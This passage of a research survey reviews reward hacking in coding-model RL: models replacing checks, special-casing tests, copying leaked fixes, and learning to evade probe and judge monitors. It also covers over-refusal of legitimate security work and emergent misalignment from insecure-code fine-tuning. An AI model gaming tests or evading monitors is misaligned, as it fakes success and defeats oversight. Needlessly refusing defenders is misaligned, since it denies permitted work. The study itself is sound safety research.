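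After fine-tuning on this set, most of the models that had resisted hacking learned to hack during reinforcement learning, though Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of problems in the final evaluation. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from its fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, its hacking rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of problems. This is good evidence that a small number of examples caused the hacking in this model.

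The examples also affected how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B replaced the check, as the examples did. But Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target.

### How far the habit spreads

Khalifa and colleagues gave three models trained on Countdown HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests. They used GPT-5-nano to identify solutions that copied expected results or returned fixed values to pass. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share identified as hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were 10% to 14%.

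The models mostly special-cased the HumanEval tests instead of replacing the check, so they carried over something broader than one trick. However, the HumanEval prompt also included a solution file, a test file, instructions to return both, and a statement that only passing counts, so the behavior might spread less to tasks in a different format.

Model families also seem to differ. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to produce hacking with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. This was harder than the researchers expected, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry hacking over from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more easily in the researchers' fine-tuning experiments.

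### Permitting the hack during training

*Inoculation prompting*, which Wichers and colleagues proposed in 2025, allows or even encourages the hack in the training prompts and removes that permission when people use the model. Training makes the hack more likely under the training prompts, but the hope is that less of this change carries over to ordinary prompts because the model learns to hack when invited, instead of whenever it gets the chance.

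Khalifa and colleagues added a note to the Countdown prompt saying that the model could pass by replacing the check. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then hacked almost every training problem, but the same trained models hacked almost none without the note.

Inoculation lowered true success early in training, because a model that hacks gets little practice at solving the problems, and true success only partly recovered. A user's prompt that resembles the note might also bring the hack back, but Khalifa and colleagues tested only prompts with and without the same note. Permitting hacks could still be useful where developers cannot remove them, particularly since learning to hack can lead to misbehaviour outside coding.

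They compared inoculation with three other methods on Qwen2.5-7B. All of them kept hacking below 20%, but they affected true success differently:

| Method | Effect on true success |
|---|---|
| Prompt that forbids changing the check | settled near 40% with mild wording, fell to zero with strict wording |
| Inoculation prompting | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Lower reward for detected hacks | recovered and kept improving |
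| Remove hacks from the fine-tuning data | about 78%, the best result |

Removing the hacks required checking each example only once, before training, while reducing the reward required software to check every rollout. In this game, however, the software only had to check whether the model had changed something it should not have. That check would not detect special-casing or a copied fix.

The size of the reduction in a hack's reward also matters. Suppose two of eight rollouts solve the problem, three hack it and three fail. If a hack earns 0.75, the average reward is 0.53, so training still reinforces the hacks. If a hack earns 0.25, the average is 0.34 and training discourages them. But if no rollout solves the problem, even a hack worth 0.25 scores above the failures and gets a positive advantage.

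### Penalties and filters driven by a monitor

Outside a simple game, developers rarely know which rollouts are hacks, so they need a monitor to detect them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested how well monitors work when the model is training against them. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems in an environment where a program could replace the function that tests it. The model learned to hack in every unmonitored run on their standard problems, although they did not tell it to hack or show it any examples.

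Hacking can start early, late or not at all, depending on chance. Wong and colleagues therefore repeated each setup ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. They classified a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model's success rate fell below half its starting value.

The monitors were either *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, or *judges*, language models that read the answer. When a penalty was subtracted from the reward for every answer the monitor flagged, the models in most runs still learned to hack in ways that the monitor missed. With judges, more of the hacks came with reassuring explanations. With probes, the models first exploited the probe's existing errors, and later their internal activations changed so that the probe worked less well.

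Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for the model to exploit, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how it will perform during training.

The rewards show how much this matters. A program earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. Suppose the penalty is 3, the monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, and the model can solve 35% of problems. The average rewards are then:

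hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempts: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Attempting problems honestly yields more reward than hacking only while the monitor catches more than 75% of hacks. If the model can solve fewer than 20% of the problems, hacking yields more reward even with this monitor.

This fits what happened when Wong and colleagues made the problems easier. Without a monitor, six of ten runs learned to hack on the easier problems, compared with all ten on the standard ones. That difference could be due to chance, but hacking also began about 70 steps later on average, which is much stronger evidence of an effect.

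### Dropping answers instead of penalising them

A penalty trains the model to avoid whatever the monitor detects, which may be the hack itself or only its appearance. Wong and colleagues also tried *screening*, which drops flagged answers from the training update. The model then gets no direct signal about how to avoid the monitor, though hacks that the monitor misses still earn the full reward.

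With probes, screening prevented the change in internal activations, but some runs still hacked by exploiting errors the probe already made. With judges, screening had no benefit over a penalty. Larger penalties suppressed hacking better but could cause other damage. In the most heavily penalised setup, where the penalty rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

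Training worked better with a more capable judge. The model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with an older Qwen judge. Using several judges may help less than expected, because different judges can fail on the same answers. In three runs, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

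Wong and colleagues recommend easier problems, more sensitive monitors, stronger judges, and using probes for screening rather than penalties. Combining such changes also reduced flattery in a medical chat task and, with a judge, false claims in biographies. But they tested one small model that did not write out its reasoning, and they knew what the main hack was. No method fully prevented hacking without lowering performance.

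### What Xiaomi did in a large run

Xiaomi saw MiMo retrieve published fixes in early experiments and tried to prevent this at several stages. It first wrote training examples in which the model recognises the mistake in its reasoning and returns to the task. It then removed later changes from the repositories' history and deleted build logs, leftover patches and caches that could reveal a solution. It also blocked access to published fixes and told the model not to look for them.

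Next, a separate "hack agent" searched the environments for remaining leaks. It found many that Xiaomi had missed, and Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent could no longer hack any of the environments. Some leaks may still have remained. Vals.ai claims in the title of a 2026 post, which Gui cites, that two thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. If that is true of the tasks in the final run, the hack agent missed many leaks.

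During training, when the agent that grades groups of rollouts confirms that a solution depends on a leaked or outside answer, the software sets that solution's reward to zero and recalculates the group's advantages. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass and one of the four copied a fix. Before the correction, each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.5. Afterwards, the rollout that copied the fix has −0.375 and the other three passing rollouts have +0.625.

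Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both the Pro and Flash models. The true rate could be higher, since the grader may miss some hacks. If it caught only 42% to 65%, like the monitors Zhong and colleagues tested on repository tasks, a detected rate of 2% would mean a true rate of about 3% to 5%. Xiaomi's grader can run code and compare several solutions, so it may catch more. But the hacks it misses keep their reward, so training can make them more common while the detected rate stays low. The 2% may also leave out other kinds of hack, because the rule for setting rewards to zero covers only leaked and outside answers.

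The figure also does not measure how often the model searches for an answer without finding one. If the model searches a clean environment, finds nothing and then writes a correct patch, this rule does not change its reward. This may partly explain why MiMo-V2.6-Flash still searched in three of the nine tasks in Gui's sealed environment.

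## Harmful requests and the side effects of narrow code training

A model can do harm by carrying out a harmful request as asked, without hacking its reward. Malware can pass every test its author writes, and a reward for passing tests would then reinforce it. Tests of the earlier script, which uploads a crafted archive to a company's website, give the same result whether the user is a hired tester or an intruder. Developers therefore train refusals with a separate signal, often from a judge model that checks whether an answer follows written rules.

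### Explanations and working programs

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts. They warn against comparing refusal rates across these sets, partly because some mix questions about a harmful topic with requests for a working program, and coding models treat the two differently. In Young and Moody's unpublished tests, thirteen coding models refused nearly all the questions but fewer of the matching code requests, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

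A model that refuses 98% of the questions and 50% of the code requests would score 88% on a benchmark with four questions for every code request, but 60% on one with one question for every four code requests. The refusal labels are also uncertain, since none of the thirteen sets comes with Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between several labellers.

*Code as a Weapon* (2026) argues that coding models should refuse more readily than general chat assistants because complying with a single request can do more damage. If the gaps that Young and Moody report are typical, coding models refuse less readily than chat assistants on the requests that matter most.

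### How PurpCode teaches its rules

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, trained Qwen models both to refuse help with attacks and to write secure code. Their team won the defenders' prize in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, where five university teams attacked coding models that five other teams had trained. The first stage, rule learning, has four steps:

1. Give the model a request together with written rules on allowed and forbidden content, and hints about any weakness that the request invites.
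2. Sample eight responses. Each begins with an analysis of the user's intent and the risks, followed by the answer.
3. Check the responses. Tests check ordinary code, Amazon's analyser CodeGuru checks security, and judge models look for help with attacks and for needless refusals.
4. Fine-tune on one response that passes, with only a short reminder in place of the full rules, so that the model learns to recall them.

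The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The two stages use these numbers of prompts:

| Kind of request | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests that invite a vulnerability | 12,000 | 78,000 |
| Requests for help with an attack | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary coding problems | 8,000 | 46,000 |
| Basic security questions | 4,000 | 11,000 |

The attack requests come from real conversations and from sets that experts or models wrote. Liu and colleagues disguised some of them with known tricks for getting around refusals. The security questions have harmless answers, so refusing to answer them earns no credit.

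The reward is normally 1 if a response passes all its checks and 0 otherwise. With this rule alone, models learned that an answer without code is always secure. For secure-coding tasks, Liu and colleagues therefore give a reward of 1 only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal without code.

This still leaves a strong incentive to refuse. Suppose eight rollouts on one such task contain two secure programs, two refusals and four vulnerable programs. The average reward is 0.45, so the refusals get a positive advantage. On these tasks, refusing earns a higher average reward than writing code unless the model's code is secure over 80% of the time. The ordinary problems and security questions have to counteract this incentive.

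### What PurpCode changed

They seem to have done so. The next table follows a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model through both stages and includes versions that Liu and colleagues trained with SafeCoder and ProSec, the secure-coding methods described earlier.

| Training | Safe responses to attack requests | Harmless security requests answered | Harmless requests with alarming words answered |
|---|---|---|---|
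| None of these | 99.1% | 90.1% | 86.8% |
| SafeCoder | 99.5% | 26.3% | 23.2% |
| ProSec | 82.5% | 94.3% | 87.2% |
| PurpCode, rule learning | 99.1% | 93.9% | 93.4% |
| PurpCode, both stages | 96.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |

The original model already responded safely to nearly every attack request, so PurpCode's main effect here was to reduce needless refusals. Unsafe responses rose from about 9 to 38 out of 1,000, which Liu and colleagues attribute to randomness. The rise is too large to come from the choice of prompts, but it may come from variation between training runs, since a run with a different sampling method still gave safe responses 99.2% of the time.

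The larger PurpCode-32B gave safe responses to 99.2% of the attack requests and answered 92.7% of the harmless security requests, while Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, scored 99.7% and 96.1%. PurpCode-32B, whose reinforcement learning used only single-turn conversations, resisted 87.8% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

PurpCode also forbids vulnerable code even for demonstration, so a lecturer who wants to show students the unsafe `unpack` should get only a description in words. In one example, a user asks for a function that sends an email and says not to consider security. The model refuses the whole request, though it could have written the function securely.

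The 2026 round of the same competition now focuses on agents. According to the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*, the agents must plan, write and validate changes across whole projects, and teams must show progress in both usefulness and safety. According to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, the winners will be announced in October, and each team will produce a research paper. Those papers are the most likely source of a successor to PurpCode.

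### When models refuse defenders

Defenders need many of the same things as attackers. The test that `unpack` lacked needs an archive crafted to overwrite a server's files, just as an attack would, so a model that refuses to make such an archive cannot write that test.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured such refusals on 2,390 prompts from legitimate defenders in a competition where students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These rates count vague answers that avoid useful detail as refusals, and the models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe outright refusals by current models. Together, the three models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and none about reading logs.

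Saying the work was authorised did not help. Prompts that mentioned the defending team or the competition were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Users may mention authorisation mostly when a request sounds suspicious, which would explain part of the difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded refused prompts to leave out the mention, and the refusal rate for those tasks fell to 13.7%. But if they retried only the refused prompts, the rate could only fall, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by chance.

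A classifier trained to predict refusals ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 83% of the time when given a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning. When given only alarming words and mentions of authorisation, it did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models apparently refuse prompts that resemble harmful ones in overall meaning, which is a poor guide to harm when attackers and defenders discuss the same things.

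A model cannot verify a claim of authorisation, and an attacker can make one too. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, therefore propose judging the technical content instead of the stated intent. They consider five things:

- how much the answer contributes to an attack
- how much harm the attack could do
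- how technically complex the request is
- how much it helps defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for it

By these criteria, a harmless archive crafted to test one's own function looks acceptable because it is simple, useful to defenders and probably a common request. The script aimed at a named company contributes more directly to an attack and helps fewer defenders. A drawback of ignoring intent is that the model would sometimes refuse a hired tester.

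*CyberDualEval* (2026) applies a similar idea to evaluation. It separates security analysis, demonstrations of a flaw and working exploits, and estimates how much a response would reduce the remaining effort needed for misuse. A developer can then see whether a model helps too much with one kind of request and refuses another too often.

### Losing refusals through harmless training

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can weaken its refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small models became substantially less safe after ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, though fine-tuning on harmful data reduced safety more. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 finding that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. They also report some decline in alignment after training on secure code.

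The ProSec result above is the clearest example from code training. Its training data contain no harmful requests, yet unsafe responses to attack requests rose from about 9 to 175 out of 1,000. One plausible reason is that the preferred answer in every ProSec pair is a program, so ProSec trains the model only to comply. SafeCoder had the opposite side effect, and its model answered only about a quarter of harmless security requests. A developer who measures only code security would miss both changes.

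A model can stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them as harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes fine-tuning three small models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with most harmful requests, but probes of their internal activations could still rank a harmful request above a harmless one over 97% of the time. This may make the damage easier to repair, since training would only have to restore the link between that representation and refusal.

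### Insecure code and answers about other things

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, where neither the request nor the answer mentioned the flaw. The models then gave harmful answers, such as malicious advice, to questions unrelated to code. This side effect is called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

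The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

To test the effect more broadly, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, keeping 600 more to check progress. They also trained copies on secure code and compared the two versions to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and a judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. One opening was about what the speaker would do if betrayed by someone they trusted. The DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code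 wrote that the speaker would threaten the person with a gun.

GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13.4 points on these sentences and 23.1 on a test of deception. The table shows how far the average score of the insecure version fell below that of the secure one, for the open models with a significant gap in at least one of two runs:

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
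| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models showed the effect in both runs, so training on insecure code does not reliably cause it. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that consistent misalignment needs more than about 200 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the original result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers a partial explanation: in the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, only the coding versions react to this data. But this does not account for the second run of Llama-3.1-70B, a general model.

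Schreiber and Goldstein cite *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), which found that fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking also caused broad misalignment, even though the content of the examples was not itself harmful. The effect was again stronger in larger models, and weak or absent in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

### The same code, requested for teaching

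In two controls run by Betley and colleagues, models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second control is more informative because its answers contain the same kind of flawed code as the training data that led to misalignment, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The misalignment appears to depend on the assistant giving a user dangerous code without saying so.

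A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), did not reproduce this difference. The original model gave no misaligned answers. After training on insecure code, 1.75% to 5.25% of answers were misaligned, depending on the run, compared with 4.5% to 7.25% across four runs with the teaching version. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the results do not show that the teaching version is worse, but they also do not suggest that it is safer.

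The control may therefore work only for some models or some wordings. Where it does work, a second possible explanation is that a request for insecure code gives the model a reason to write it in that situation, so training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves elsewhere. Inoculation prompting relies on the same idea.

### Whether the model takes on a character

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of assistant would write such answers and then behaves like that assistant everywhere. The original teaching control and the large effect on deception in GPT-4o both support this explanation. Pretraining text contains many malicious characters, so the model would not have to learn a new one.

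Studies of models' internals give some support for this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on different harmful data and found similar directions in them, meaning patterns of activation that researchers can measure, add or remove. Removing one model's direction from another model reduced the second model's misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports a related argument that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment in one subject and achieves a lower loss. To be harmful only in code, a model would have to learn both the harmful behaviour and to confine it to code.

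In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the character account. They used the model's activations before harmful training to measure how close each test prompt was to the training prompts. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the trained model, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and each model's best-performing layer, so single answers are less predictable than the figure suggests.

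Li and colleagues also changed the format of the data while keeping its content. In one data set, the assistant says it has unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They rewrote this answer as a function that returns the same sentence. Such format changes cut misalignment by 52.5% on average across their data sets. The format should matter much less if the model simply inferred a character from what the assistant says.

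The shared directions did not extend to code either. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

Their last argument is weaker. They told models that had not been trained on insecure code to act evil and found almost no average correlation between distance and harm (−0.08), compared with −0.75 for models that had. But the average combines very different results. For the Olmo model, the correlation was nearly the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after training (−0.65). Training could also produce a partial change of character that appears mostly in situations resembling the training data. The results are stronger evidence against a complete change of character than against any change at all.

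### Incoherence, chosen questions and too much training

Researchers usually exclude incoherent answers because a judge might mistake confusion for malice. In the experiment with the teaching control, models trained on insecure code scored 93 to 95 out of 100 for coherence, about the same as the original model's 93, so confusion does not explain their misaligned answers. The teaching versions scored lower, at 87 to 91, which makes their results harder to interpret.

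The choice of questions explains more, including the fall from 20% to 6%. Some questions also invite answers about the subject the model was trained on. One of the original eight is about making money quickly, and a model trained on risky financial advice may answer it badly without having generalised beyond finance. But GPT-4o also got worse on the 240 neutral sentences, so the choice of questions inflates the effect but does not account for all of it.

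Schreiber and Goldstein, who emphasise the amount of training, saved each open model every few steps and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned in other areas. Stopping at the last safe point kept an average of 93% of the coding skill. In one DeepSeek run, that point came after 8 of 40 steps. This timing fits several explanations, including that a model learns the task first and takes on a character later.

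*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that a difference in answer length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. With answer lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The effect is real in some models, and its size depends on the model, the format, the questions and the length of training. A general character probably explains part of it, but Li and colleagues' results show that similarity to the training data also matters.

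### From small data sets to large-scale training

Every training example in the insecure-code experiments had a flaw. Ordinary instruction data also contain insecure programs, but these are mixed with many secure ones and a wide range of other tasks. OpenCodeInstruct, for instance, has five million examples, nearly a thousand times as many as Schreiber and Goldstein used. We therefore cannot use their rates to predict what a small share of insecure code does in a large mixture. Developers also usually train for refusals and general behaviour afterwards, which may remove the effect or only hide it.

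Reinforcement learning is a more direct reason for concern. Li and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but they cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, "Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL". In that study, the misaligned behaviour followed from hacks the model learned during training, not from a set of bad answers built for the purpose. Countdown-Code also showed that hacking can spread to other coding tasks, though it did not test behaviour outside code.

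Early stopping may not help in large-scale reinforcement learning, where training continues for as long as the pass rate keeps rising. It works when the model learns a narrow task within a few steps and gains little afterwards.

The small experiments apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes an existing model on a few thousand of its own programs. The amount of data and the method are similar, and perhaps nobody has checked the programs for vulnerabilities. The company can test the model on harmful requests, legitimate security requests and questions unrelated to code, both before and after fine-tuning, and compare the results.
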